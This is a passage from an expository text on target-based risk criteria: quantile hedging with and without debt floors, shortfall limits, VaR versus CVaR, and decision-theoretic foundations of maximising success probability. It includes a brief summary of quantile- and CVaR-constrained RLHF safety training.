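Φ(Φ⁻¹((50 + m)/(100 + m)) + 0.4).

| Debt allowed | Fails if the share ends below | Success probability | Expected shortfall | Mean squared shortfall |
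|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 0.655 | 34.5 | 3,450 |
| 400 | 76 | 0.954 | 23 | 11,600 |
| 4,900 | 62 | 0.997 | 16 | 80,000 |
| 49,900 | 53 | 0.9998 | 12 | 600,000 |

Each increase in the debt limit raises the success probability and lowers the expected shortfall, so an agent with either aim would borrow as much as it could. With no limit on debt, neither agent has a best policy, because it can always improve its score by accepting a larger but rarer loss.

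The expected shortfall decreases because it equals the average payout on the contract, which always sells for 50. Since the share has a positive drift, market prices overstate the probability of a fall, and more so for deeper falls. The real probability of ending below 98 is 69% of the pricing probability, while for 62 it is 32%. The linear agent makes money on average by selling overpriced insurance, and insurance against the deepest falls is the most overpriced. If prices matched the real probabilities, the average payout would always be 50 and the linear agent would not care how much debt it took on, but the pass/fail agent would still want the largest debt available.

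A quadratic loss reverses the ranking, because the mean squared shortfall grows with the debt. Even without a floor, an agent who minimised the mean squared shortfall would end in debt in only about 1% of cases and would owe more than 35 in one case in a thousand. Partial credit for near misses is therefore no substitute for a floor. Without a floor, the agent needs a loss function that penalises large shortfalls more than proportionally.

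### When a best policy exists

Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan (2025), in *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection*, study when an investor has a best portfolio in a market with a single trading period and a fixed list of assets. Their central condition is "sensitivity to large losses", which a utility or risk limit satisfies if any gamble that might lose money becomes unacceptable under it when scaled up far enough. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a best portfolio exists in every market without riskless profits if and only if either the investor's utility or the risk limit satisfies this condition.

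For many utility functions, this depends on how the harm of a large loss compares with the benefit of an equally large gain. The investor is sensitive to large losses if the ratio of harm to benefit grows without limit as the amounts increase. For an investor who maximises the expected result, the ratio is always one. Baggiani and colleagues describe such an investor borrowing ever more to buy a bond that seldom defaults. They note that a cap on borrowing often restores a best portfolio by restricting what the investor may hold, without changing the investor's aim.

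An agent that minimises expected shortfall is harder to tempt in this way, because it places no value on gains above the target. If it keeps scaling up the same gamble, the losses eventually outweigh the gains. In the debt example, it avoids that outcome by switching to a rarer disaster each time it borrows more, but it can do this only if the market offers contracts on ever rarer events.

The four-state market has no such contracts, so the linear hedger there has a best policy even without a floor. With a budget of 10, it pays in full in states 2, 3 and 4 and puts the whole shortfall in state 1, where a payoff costs the most relative to the state's real probability. The shortfall there is 50 on a debt of 10, so the hedger must borrow 40. Removing the floor lowers its expected shortfall from 20 to 12.5. The pass/fail hedger can also cover any three states, but it has no reason to choose state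 1 for the failure, because a shortfall of 200 in state 4 would give the same success probability of 0.75.

### Whose floor it is

Nobody would pay 50 for a promise of 5,000 from an agent that owned only 100. A trader at a large bank can sell such promises because the bank's capital backs them. Armstrong and Brigo (2017) argue in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* that it may be perfectly rational for a trader to risk enormous losses. If the trades bring down the bank, the trader loses only a job and possibly a reputation.

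Armstrong and Brigo model this with a utility function in which large losses count less than proportionally. In their proof, the trader buys a payoff with two values, a gain in most cases and a huge loss in a rare one, much like the insurance contract above. If money in the worst states can be arbitrarily expensive relative to their real probability, the trader can get as close as it likes to the highest possible utility. Limits on the average loss in the tail do not prevent this. Armstrong and Brigo show that a risk manager can restrain the trader with a limit on expected utility, calculated with an ordinary concave utility function. Modest concavity is enough, which fits the finding that a quadratic loss function discourages large debts.

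*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) treats a risk-neutral trader with limited liability as the worst case for a risk manager, and points out that bank shareholders have limited liability too. The trader's wealth has a floor of zero, but that floor doesn't limit the losses the trader can impose on others. A floor protects other people only if it also covers their losses, including any side effects if the agent is artificial.

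### Barski's limit on the shortfall

The floor in standard quantile hedging protects the hedging account, but the hedger may still go bankrupt. When the hedge of a call fails, the seller owes the buyer and must find the money elsewhere. In *On the shortfall risk control*, Michał Barski argues that even the best hedge can therefore ruin its user. If the hedge doesn't cover prices above a cutoff, the unpaid debt has no upper limit, so there is some chance that it will exceed the hedger's wealth, however large that is.

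Barski's remedy is to set a limit L in each state that the shortfall must never exceed. The limit could be a fixed sum that the hedger could pay from other funds, or a percentage of the claim. A hedger who considers some share prices unrealistic could apply the limit only to the others. The hedger must then always hold at least H − L where the limit applies, so this amount replaces zero as the floor. If the budget is too small to buy this minimum, no hedge can meet the limit.

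The hedger first buys the minimum payoff, then spends the remaining capital turning failures into successes. Success in a state requires only a further L, since the hedger already has the rest of the claim. With Z = dP*/dP, the extra cost per unit of real-world probability is Z·L, so the hedger covers the states where Z·L, rather than Z·H, is below a cutoff.

When no set of whole states uses the budget exactly, the hedger can again maximise the expected success ratio. Barski proves a modified Neyman-Pearson lemma for this case, in which the fraction φ of the claim paid in each state must be at least φ* = (H − L)/H. The best φ is 1 where dP/dQ* is above a cutoff, φ* where it is below, and a value between the two where it equals the cutoff.

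The proof reduces the problem to the original one. Barski replaces φ with (φ − φ*)/(1 − φ*), which measures where the payment lies between the minimum and the full claim and can take any value from zero to one. He then weights both sets of probabilities by 1 − φ*. This changes their ratio only by a constant factor, so the ordinary lemma gives the solution.

In the four-state market, a limit on the shortfall can settle a choice that the pass/fail score leaves open. With a budget of 20, the quantile hedger could cover states 1 and 2 and either state 3 or state 4. If the shortfall must be 50 or less, the hedger has to hold at least 50 in state 4, which costs 5. Covering states 1 and 2 costs another 10, leaving 5. That is exactly enough to cover the rest of the claim in state 4, whereas covering state 3 would cost 10. The success probability is still 0.75, but the hedger can no longer choose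 to default on the debt of 100.

For a call with strike K and a fixed limit c, the hedger delivers the payoff of the original call at some share prices and that of a call with strike K + c at the others. The choice of prices depends on the aim. Barski works out the case in which the drift is positive and less than σ²:

- To maximise the success probability, the hedger pays the full claim at low prices and at very high ones, and falls short only in between.
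- To maximise the expected success ratio, it pays the full claim up to a cutoff price.
- To minimise the expected shortfall, it pays the full claim above a cutoff price.

The very high prices return to the success set in the first case because the hedger needs only c more to succeed at any price above K + c, however large the debt. The hedger therefore no longer has a reason to give up the highest prices.

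The table applies Barski's formulas to the three-month call, which has a strike of 110. The budget is 1, compared with 2.5 for a perfect hedge, and the limit is 15.

| Aim | Limit | Share prices at which the hedge falls short | Success probability | Expected shortfall | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest success probability | None | Above 124 | 0.91 | 1.97 | Unlimited |
| Highest success probability | 15 | 119 to about 220 | 0.86 | 1.88 | 15 |
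| Lowest expected shortfall | None | 110 to 129.5 | 0.77 | 1.78 | 19.5 |
| Lowest expected shortfall | 15 | 110 to 130.3 | 0.76 | 1.78 | 15 |

The limit lowers the quantile hedger's success probability by about 5 percentage points, but the creditor no longer faces an unlimited loss. It makes almost no difference to the linear hedger, whose worst shortfall was already close to the limit. Very high prices are also back in the success set, but this has little practical effect here because the share is extremely unlikely to more than double in three months.

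### The price of a guarantee

A guarantee lowers the chance of success more when it uses up most of the budget. Suppose the agent in the 50-to-100 example may not run up any debt and must end with at least 40. Krabichler and Wunsch adapt a result from *Reaching goals by a deadline* to show that the best policy is to keep 40 in cash and spend the other 10 on a digital option that pays 60, so the agent ends with either 100 or 40. Since 10 is a sixth of 60, the probability of reaching 100 is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/6) + 0.4), or about 0.285.

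| Guaranteed minimum | Success probability | Expected shortfall | Mean squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.655 | 34.5 | 3,450 |
| 20 | 0.532 | 37.4 | 2,990 |
| 40 | 0.285 | 42.9 | 2,570 |
| 45 | 0.175 | 45.4 | 2,500 |

The guarantee of 40 cuts the agent's chance of success by more than half and raises its expected shortfall by about 8. To have both the guarantee and the original 0.655 chance of success, the agent would need to start with 70, put 40 in cash and spend 30 on the option.

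Whether the guarantee is worthwhile depends on how much worse a large shortfall is than a small one. The guarantee cuts the mean squared shortfall by a quarter, so an agent with a quadratic loss would prefer it to no guarantee. Given a free choice of payoffs, that agent would instead buy a smoother one, which has the same expected shortfall of 42.9 as the guarantee of 40 but never reaches 100. A hard floor therefore better protects someone who needs the full 100 but could not survive on less than 40.

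Browne (1999), in *Beating a moving target*, combined a goal and a floor for a fund manager with no deadline. The manager earns a bonus for beating a benchmark, such as a share index, by a set percentage, but loses the job if the fund first falls behind the benchmark by another set percentage. The best policy keeps a constant proportion of the fund in each asset, however close the manager is to the bonus or to dismissal, so it avoids the enormous last-day bets of the 50-to-100 example.

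### When failure really is binary

Sometimes a near miss is as bad as a disaster, and giving it partial credit would be a mistake. Wendt (1998) gives the example of an American football team that is 90 yards from scoring with time about to run out. Its best chance is a Hail Mary, a very long throw that will probably fail. A short pass would be easier to complete, but the yards gained would be worthless once time ran out. If the team had only one yard to go, the same aim of scoring would favour a cautious play.

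A missed launch window is similar. Suppose a spacecraft can leave for Mars only during a short period about every 26 months. One plan would certainly have it ready a day late, while a riskier plan has a 60% chance of being on time but would otherwise take three months longer. Minimising the expected delay favours the first plan, even though it is sure to miss the window. The case is even clearer when failure means death, as it did for the gambler who had to repay a loan shark.

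When a company becomes insolvent, the size of the shortfall matters to its creditors but not to its owners. If the company owes 100, the owners get nothing whether its assets are worth 90 or 10, but the creditors recover far more if the assets are worth 90. A pass/fail score might therefore suit the owners, while the creditors would prefer one that counted the size of the shortfall. Similarly, Browne's fund manager may lose the job whether the final loss is small or large, but the fund's clients bear the whole loss.

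When failure is binary, it is reasonable to give no credit for a near miss, but not to remove the floor on losses. The football team can only lose the game, however risky its throw. If an agent is scored pass/fail and can borrow, it can keep improving its chances by promising sums it could never pay. The people left to cover the debt would care a great deal whether it was 400 or 4,900.

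## Value at risk and conditional value at risk

A bank's creditors and regulators bear some of the losses that the bank can't cover, so they want to limit its risks in advance. A limit on value at risk (VaR) restricts how often large losses occur but, like the pass/fail score, doesn't account for how large they are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the average loss in the worst cases.

### Definitions

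Let L be the loss, with gains counted as negative losses, and let α be a confidence level such as 95%. The VaR at level α is the smallest amount c for which P(L ≤ c) is at least α. A bank with a 95% daily VaR of 10 million loses more than that on at most 5% of days.

A VaR limit sets a minimum success probability. If the loss L is the target H minus the final result V, then a 95% VaR of zero or less means that V reaches H with probability at least 0.95. Quantile hedging is a dynamic form of VaR that looks for the cheapest trading strategy that meets such a limit.

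The CVaR at level α is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines it as the average of the losses at or above the VaR, and assumes that losses vary continuously. Without that assumption, a single outcome may fall partly inside the worst 1 − α of cases and partly outside. Suppose a bond loses 100 with probability 4% and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95% VaR is zero. The worst 5% of cases are the 4% with a loss and another 1% without one, so the 95% CVaR is (4 × 100 + 1 × 0)/5 = 80. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the theory to cases like this, which are common because many risk models use a finite list of scenarios.

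### Building a tail average from shortfalls

Rockafellar and Uryasev's main result in the earlier paper is that

CVaR = the minimum over c of c + E[(L − c)+]/(1 − α).

E[(L − c)+] is the average amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold c. It is the expected shortfall of an agent whose target is to lose no more than c.

Raising c by one unit adds 1 to the first term and reduces the second by about P(L > c)/(1 − α). This lowers the total as long as the probability of exceeding c is greater than 1 − α, so the total is smallest when c is the VaR. The total is then the VaR plus the average excess over it in the worst cases, which is the CVaR. For the bond, the total is 80 + 0.2c for any c between 0 and 100, so the minimum is 80, at c = 0.

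Adding a sure gain of 10 lowers CVaR by exactly 10, because the threshold moves with the losses. Expected shortfall lacks this property, as we saw with gamble A, because its target is fixed.

The formula also makes CVaR easy to minimise. With a list of scenarios, the problem often becomes a linear program, whereas minimising VaR requires integer programming, as *CVaR proxies for minimizing scenario-based value-at-risk* explains. Rockafellar and Uryasev tested their method on a portfolio of Japanese shares and options with a 95% CVaR of 2,022,060. Adjusting the best single position reduced this to 363,556, and adjusting four positions together reduced it to 37,335. Another of their hedges had a VaR of −205,927, so it gained at least 205,927 in 95% of cases, but its CVaR, the average loss in the other 5%, was 1,183,040.

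### Diversification and coherence

VaR can increase when an investor spreads risk. Suppose an investor buys two of the bonds described above, and they default independently. The chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the 95% VaR of the pair is 100, even though each bond has a VaR of zero on its own.

| Holding | Chance of no loss | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
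| One bond | 0.96 | 0 | 80 |
| Two units of the same bond | 0.96 | 0 | 160 |
| Two independent bonds | 0.92 | 100 | 103 |

An investor with a VaR limit of zero could hold two units of one bond but not one unit each of two independent bonds. An agent that maximised its chance of avoiding any loss would also choose the two units of one bond. Under CVaR, holding the two independent bonds is much safer.

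Subadditivity requires that the risk of a combined position never exceed the sum of the risks of its parts. GlobalCapital's *VaR vs. Expected Tail Loss* credits Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath with showing that VaR is not subadditive. Subadditivity is one of the four axioms that define a coherent risk measure. The other three are that larger losses in every state must not lower the risk, that doubling a position must double its risk, and that adding a sure gain must lower the risk by exactly the amount of the gain. VaR satisfies these three, and CVaR satisfies all four.

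### What a VaR limit makes an investor do

A VaR limit also affects which risks an investor takes. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, model an investor with an ordinary utility function, who values each extra unit of wealth less than the one before. The investor trades continuously in a complete market until a fixed date. The VaR limit caps the probability of ending below a target at, say, 1%.

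Under the best plan, the investor ends above the target in good states and exactly on it in intermediate states. The investor buys no protection for the bad states, which have a total probability of exactly 1%, because guaranteeing the target there would cost the most relative to their real probability. Which states count as bad doesn't depend on the investor's wealth or attitude to risk.

The investor pays for protection in the intermediate states by accepting less wealth in all other states. In the bad states, the investor therefore ends up poorer than someone with no risk limit.

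Basak and Shapiro propose limiting expected losses instead, measured as the cost today of insuring the whole shortfall from the target. This measure resembles expected shortfall but weights losses by market prices rather than real-world probabilities. An investor under this limit partly insures the bad states and ends with more wealth in them than an unrestricted investor.

The table applies their formulas to their main numerical case, rescaled to a starting sum of 100 and a target of 90 after one year. The VaR limit allows a 1% chance of ending below 90, and the alternative caps the cost of insuring the shortfall at 1.

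| Investor | Chance of ending below 90 | Expected shortfall | Average wealth in the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 28% | 5.1 | 40 |
| VaR limit | 1% | 0.5 | 35 |
| Limit on expected losses | 3% | 0.4 | 65 |

The VaR limit greatly reduces both the chance of missing the target and the expected shortfall, but the investor ends up about a tenth poorer than one with no limit, in good states and in the worst 1% of cases. Across a range of parameters, Basak and Shapiro find that losses in the bad states are 1% to 10% larger than with no limit. These losses are often two to ten times as large as under the proposed alternative, although the difference nearly disappears for a cautious investor with a three-month horizon.

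The VaR limit can also encourage gambling before the deadline. If the market has fallen and the investor is in danger of missing the target, the best plan is to hold more in shares than an unrestricted investor would, to try to get back to 90. After an even larger fall, the investor gives up on the target and returns to an ordinary portfolio. Under the limit on expected losses, the investor never holds a larger fraction of wealth in shares than an unrestricted investor would.

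Later models disagree about how serious these problems are. Basak and Shapiro predict that investors with VaR limits will make falling markets more volatile, but Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, find in a related model that such investors tend to reduce volatility. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, find that when share prices can jump, the investor moves closer to insuring every state, so the extra losses in the worst states are less of a problem.

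### The case for quantiles

Estimating VaR doesn't require estimating how large the losses beyond it are. Suppose a bank estimates its 95% CVaR from 100 daily losses by averaging the five largest. If the largest is 500 instead of 50, the CVaR estimate rises by 90, while the VaR estimate stays the same. A freak day or a data-entry error like this therefore doesn't distort the VaR estimate, but the estimate also doesn't reflect the size of a real disaster.

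VaR is less robust than CVaR when a small change in probability moves an outcome across the boundary of the tail. If the bond's default probability rises from 4% to 6%, its 95% VaR jumps from 0 to 100, while its CVaR rises only from 80 to 100.

Forecasts of VaR are easier to check against data than forecasts of CVaR. If a bank's 95% VaR forecasts are right, its losses should exceed them on about 5% of days. A regulator can also rank rival forecasts by their average score, where a forecast c scores (1 − α)c + (L − c)+ if the actual loss is L. The expected score is Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression multiplied by 1 − α, so it is lowest when c is the true VaR. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if there is a score whose expected value is lowest when the forecast is correct.

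CVaR is not elicitable on its own, meaning that no scoring rule always gives the true CVaR the best expected score. Suppose one portfolio always loses 10, and another loses 20 with probability 2.5% and otherwise nothing. Both have a 95% CVaR of 10. If such a rule existed, 10 would be the best forecast for each portfolio, and so also for a fair coin toss between them, because a forecast's expected score for the coin toss is the average of its expected scores for the two portfolios. But the worst 5% of the coin toss consists of a loss of 20 with probability 1.25% and a loss of 10 with probability 3.75%, so its CVaR is 12.5.

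Some critics concluded that regulators could not properly compare CVaR forecasts. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel answered this objection in 2016 by proving that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair. If a bank forecasts a VaR of v and a positive CVaR of e, one suitable score is

log(e) + (v + (L − v)+/(1 − α))/e.

The average of the large bracket is smallest when v is the true VaR, and its smallest value is the true CVaR. If we call the average m, then log(e) + m/e is lowest when e = m. A forecaster therefore gets the best average score by reporting both numbers honestly. The score depends heavily on the few days when losses exceed v, so telling a good CVaR forecast from a bad one can take a lot of data.

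### The change in the Basel rules

Basak and Shapiro note that, from January 1998, the Basel Committee allowed large banks to use VaR to set the capital they hold against market risk. The Committee's newer market-risk standard replaces the 99% VaR with a 97.5% CVaR, which it calls "expected shortfall". For normally distributed losses the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. The change matters for rare, large losses. For example, a bond that loses 100 with probability 0.9% has a 99% VaR of zero but a 97.5% CVaR of 36. Supervisors still check banks' models by counting the days on which losses exceed VaR.

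The Committee's standard binds banks only where national authorities adopt it, and adoption has been slow. In 2025 the European Commission postponed the new capital calculation for EU banks to January 2027. American regulators proposed a version in 2023 but had not put it into force by the end of 2025.

### Hedging to minimise CVaR

A hedger can use Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula to minimise the CVaR of its shortfall. For each threshold c, the hedger finds the hedge with the lowest expected shortfall on a reduced claim, (H − c)+, then chooses the c that gives the lowest CVaR. In the four-state market with a budget of 10, a hedger who averages over the worst half of cases pays 0, 0, 10 and 80, the same as under the quadratic loss. A hedger who averages over the worst quarter pays 0, 0, 16.7 and 66.7, the same as under extreme caution.

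Schied (2003), in *On the Neyman-Pearson problem for law-invariant risk measures and robust utility functionals*, solves a closely related problem in which an agent must raise a given sum today by promising a future payment of at most K, and wants the promise with the lowest CVaR. If the sum is below a critical value, the best promise is all-or-nothing. Above that value, the agent combines an ordinary loan with a smaller all-or-nothing promise.

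The agent that has 50 and needs 100 faces the same problem. Its shortfall is at most 100, and any plan that spends exactly 50 leaves a shortfall worth 50 at market prices. Schied's result gives the following plans for a share with a volatility of 20% and a drift of 8%.

| Share of worst cases averaged | Final wealth | Probability of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 81% or more | 100 or nothing | 0.345 |
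| 70% | 71 or nothing | 0.18 |
| 50% | 54 or nothing | 0.03 |
| 5% | 50 | Practically zero |

If an agent minimises CVaR over nearly all cases, it makes the same bet as an agent with a pass/fail score. If it averages only over the worst 5%, it keeps its money in cash. Between these extremes, it gives up any chance of reaching 100 but still accepts some risk of ruin. Minimising CVaR therefore rules out all-or-nothing results only if the tail is small enough.

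### Quantile limits in language-model training

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the language model to earn a high average reward. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Expectations*, argue that this does too little to control rare but catastrophic outputs, such as insecure code. Their method, Quantile-Guided Alignment, lets a developer specify an improvement at any quantile of the reward and changes the reward so that training enforces it. They report better results in the targeted tails on conversation and coding tasks, with no loss of overall performance.

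*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to harmful responses. An existing method, Safe RLHF, trains a separate model to give each response a cost for harmfulness, then limits the average cost. The paper's method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. The aim is first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the new model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any quantile.

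In practice, RAD requires a minimum total improvement,

∫ w(q)·(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q))+ dq ≥ κ,

where Q_ref(q) and Q_new(q) are the two models' costs at quantile q, and the weights w(q) determine which quantiles matter. Equal weights target the average cost, a spike at one quantile targets VaR, and equal weights on the upper tail alone target CVaR. The plus sign means that a deterioration at one quantile does not cancel an improvement at another. A model could therefore meet the requirement while getting worse in places. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if no such deterioration remains, which they say is typical near the end of training.

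They tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with κ set to 10. The cost model classified responses to test prompts as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o-mini, a separate model, compared responses to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests not used in training. The table gives averages over three training runs, with standard deviations unless these were close to zero.

| Training method | Share of safe responses | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF / tied / more harmful |
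|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.55 | 12 ± 3% / 20 ± 1% / 68 ± 3% |
| Safe RLHF | 0.93 | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 38 ± 7% / 22 ± 15% / 40 ± 8% |
| RAD, VaR weights | 0.88 ± 0.10 | 40 ± 11% / 29 ± 17% / 32 ± 10% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 0.97 | 29 ± 8% / 47 ± 2% / 25 ± 7% |

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD produces more safe responses than Safe RLHF, but only five of the seven weightings they tried did so. The VaR weighting varied widely between runs and did no better than Safe RLHF even at the quantile it targeted. The CVaR weighting gave the highest share of safe responses and much lower costs in the tail, but its average cost was higher than under Safe RLHF, and the reward model rated its responses as less helpful.

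The cost model used in training also measured the share of safe responses, so those figures may make every trained model look safer than it is. On HarmBench, a more independent test, the version with CVaR weights beat Safe RLHF slightly more often than it lost, but the gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

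## Is it rational to care only about reaching a target?

An agent who maximises the chance of reaching a fixed target satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice, even though this goal ignores how large a failure is. Maximising a quantile of the result, such as the median, also ignores the size of a failure, but it breaks at least one of the axioms and may lead the agent to abandon its own plans halfway through.

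### A utility function with a single step

In expected-utility theory, each result has a number, its utility, and a rational agent chooses the gamble with the highest average utility. The pass/fail score is one possible utility, equal to 1 for any result of 100 or more and 0 for any lower result. Its average is the probability of success, so maximising that probability is a case of maximising expected utility.

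In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. Success probability satisfies all four:

- Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two gambles, which here means comparing two probabilities.
- Transitivity requires an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z, and any ranking by a single number has this property.
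- Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. If their success probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a coin toss between X and Z is as good as Y.
- Independence requires that an agent who prefers X to Y keeps that preference when both carry the same risk of turning into some third gamble. In the first section, gamble A reached 100 with probability 0.6 and C did so with probability 0.35. If a coin toss decides whether the agent gets its chosen gamble or nothing, the probabilities fall to 0.3 and 0.175, and A is still better.

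The other two criteria also satisfy the axioms. An agent who maximises the expected result has a utility equal to the result, and one who minimises the expected shortfall has a utility that rises with the result up to 100 and then stays level. The axioms therefore don't determine which of the three criteria the agent should adopt.

The step function lacks some properties that economists usually want. It is flat on both sides of the target, so the agent is indifferent between 0 and 99. It also jumps at 100. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) includes a stronger continuity axiom, taken from earlier work, that rules out the jump. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers none of a series of gambles to Y can't prefer their limit to Y either. A pass/fail agent likes sure payments of 99, 99.9, 99.99 and so on no better than nothing, but it prefers their limit, 100.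 This is a fault only if the thing the agent wants has no such jump itself, and a ticket that costs 100 does have one, because 99.99 won't buy it.

Breaking ties by expected shortfall, as the start-up investor could, would stop the agent from being indifferent between 0 and 99, but it would violate the original continuity axiom. Suppose X and Y both succeed with probability 0.6 and X has the smaller expected shortfall, while Z succeeds with probability 0.5. The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But mixing even a tiny chance of Z into X gives a success probability below 0.6, which makes the mixture worse than Y, so no mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. The agent can satisfy all four axioms by adding a very small reward for each unit of money up to the target.

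### A target the agent does not know

Suppose the agent knows only how likely various targets are. Let T be the target and X the result of a gamble, and suppose the two are independent. A result of x is enough with probability P(T ≤ x), so the overall chance of success is

P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(T ≤ x)·P(X = x) = E[U(X)], where U(x) = P(T ≤ x).

The agent therefore maximises expected utility, where the utility of any amount is the chance that it will meet the target. Castagnoli and Li Calzi show that the argument also works in reverse. If we rescale a bounded, increasing utility function to run from 0 to 1, it has the form of a cumulative probability distribution, apart from a technicality about jumps, so we can read it as beliefs about a target.

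In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) extend this result to Leonard Savage's axioms, which let agents supply their own probabilities. They conclude that nobody can tell from an agent's choices whether it is maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target. They also point out that the usual way of measuring utility already produces a probability. The utility of 90, for example, is the chance of getting the best result, and otherwise the worst, that the agent considers exactly as good as a sure 90.

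The choice among the first section's three gambles depends heavily on the agent's beliefs about the target. A pays 100 with probability 0.6, B pays 90 for certain, and C pays 300 with probability 0.35. In the table, every target in the stated range is equally likely.

| Target | Chance that A is enough | Chance that B is enough | Chance that C is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.35 |
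| Between 80 and 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Between 0 and 100 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Between 0 and 300 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

When the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a result of x in that range reaches it with probability x/100. The chance of failure is then the expected shortfall from 100, divided by 100. An agent who maximises its chance of success therefore makes the same choices as one who minimises the expected shortfall from a known target of 100. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300, and 300 is the highest possible result, the agent maximises the expected result.

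All three criteria therefore maximise a chance of success, but they differ in how certain the target is. B ranks above A once the range of possible targets extends below 75.

The loss functions x^p also correspond to beliefs about the target. Risk aversion corresponds to a belief that low targets are likelier than high ones. For example, an agent who minimises the mean squared shortfall from 100 (p = 2) acts as if there were a 75% chance that 50 would be enough. With p = 0.5 that chance is 29%, and as p falls towards zero, the agent acts as if it were increasingly certain to need the full 100.

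The translation works only if there is a worst possible result. If the target is uncertain but lies between 0 and 100, any debt misses it, however large or small, so the agent still needs a floor.

It also matters whether the agent is really unsure of the target. A student who thinks the pass mark could be anything from 40 to 60 has good reason to value each extra mark in that range, even if she cares only about passing. A creditor owed exactly 100 knows the target, but would still rather receive 90 than nothing. Describing the creditor as unsure of the target predicts the right choices but gives the wrong reason for them. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three things the target might represent, including a threshold for ruin that the agent knows only roughly, but admit that none is completely convincing.

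### Several targets, and targets that vary

Bordley and LiCalzi also apply the idea to groups. Suppose two people share a decision, and each has an independent target that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Alone, each would be indifferent between a sure 50 and a coin toss for 100 or nothing. If the result must meet both targets, the sure 50 succeeds with probability 0.25 and the coin toss with probability 0.5. If meeting either target is enough, the sure 50 succeeds with probability 0.75 and the coin toss still with probability 0.5. A group of risk-neutral people can therefore seek risk when it must satisfy every member and avoid risk when satisfying one is enough.

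The equivalence with expected utility requires the target to be independent of the result, which is rarely true in hedging. For the debtor who owed 100 apples in good weather and 130 in bad, 110 apples would cover the debt only in good weather, so no single utility can be assigned to 110 apples. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, study rankings by the probability of reaching a target that may depend on the result, of which expected utility is a special case.

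Bordley and LiCalzi suggest that agents can sometimes restore independence by measuring results differently. For example, someone who needs a certain real income can correct a wage offer for inflation before comparing it with the target. A hedger can likewise subtract the debt from the holdings. The target for this surplus is zero in every state, so quantile hedging maximises expected utility, with a utility function that has a step at zero.

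### Fixing the probability instead of the target

An agent can fix a probability and maximise the level it reaches with that probability, instead of fixing a target and maximising the probability of reaching it. The economist Charles Manski examined this approach in 1988, and *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) gave it a full set of axioms. Rostek's agent chooses a number τ between 0 and 1 and ranks gambles by the τ-quantile of their results, which is defined in the same way as the VaR of a loss at level τ.

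| Quantile | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.25 | 0 | 90 | 0 | B |
| τ = 0.5 (the median) | 100 | 90 | 0 | A |
| τ = 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 300 | C |

The median maximiser chooses A, as an agent with a target of 100 would. Their choices differ if we add a fourth gamble that pays 110 with probability 0.51 and otherwise nothing. Its median is 110, so the median maximiser switches to it, while the agent with the fixed target stays with A, which has a higher chance of reaching 100.

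The agent judges every gamble by its worst result at τ = 0 and by its best at τ = 1. Manski, and later Rostek, show that a lower τ means stronger aversion to downside risk.

Rostek's central axiom requires every option to have a pivotal event, whose outcome alone determines how good the option is. The agent doesn't care if other outcomes change, as long as the better ones stay at least as good as the pivotal outcome and the worse ones stay no better than it. Her other axioms require a complete and transitive ranking, at least one strict preference, beliefs that add up like probabilities, and events that the agent can divide into pieces too small to reverse a strict preference.

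A median maximiser's bets reveal little about its beliefs. It is indifferent between a bet that wins with probability 0.3 and one that wins with probability 0.2, since both usually lose. Rostek recovers the beliefs by letting each bet also win on a third event, which has probability 0.25 and can't occur together with either original event. The chances of winning become 0.55 and 0.45, and the agent now prefers the first bet because it usually wins.

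If an agent satisfies independence, giving two gambles the same chance of some other outcome does not change how it ranks them. A median maximiser can violate this. It prefers A, with a median of 100, to B, with a median of 90. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the organiser will cancel whichever gamble it chooses and pay nothing. A then pays 100 with probability 0.42, so its median is zero, while B pays 90 with probability 0.7 and still has a median of 90. The median maximiser now prefers B. An agent with a target of 100 prefers A in both cases.

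The agent gives up independence but can rank gambles without knowing how much better one outcome is than another. Rostek's examples include careers and grades from A to F, which have an order but no natural distance between them. The agent's choice is also robust to extreme outcomes, as an estimate of VaR is.

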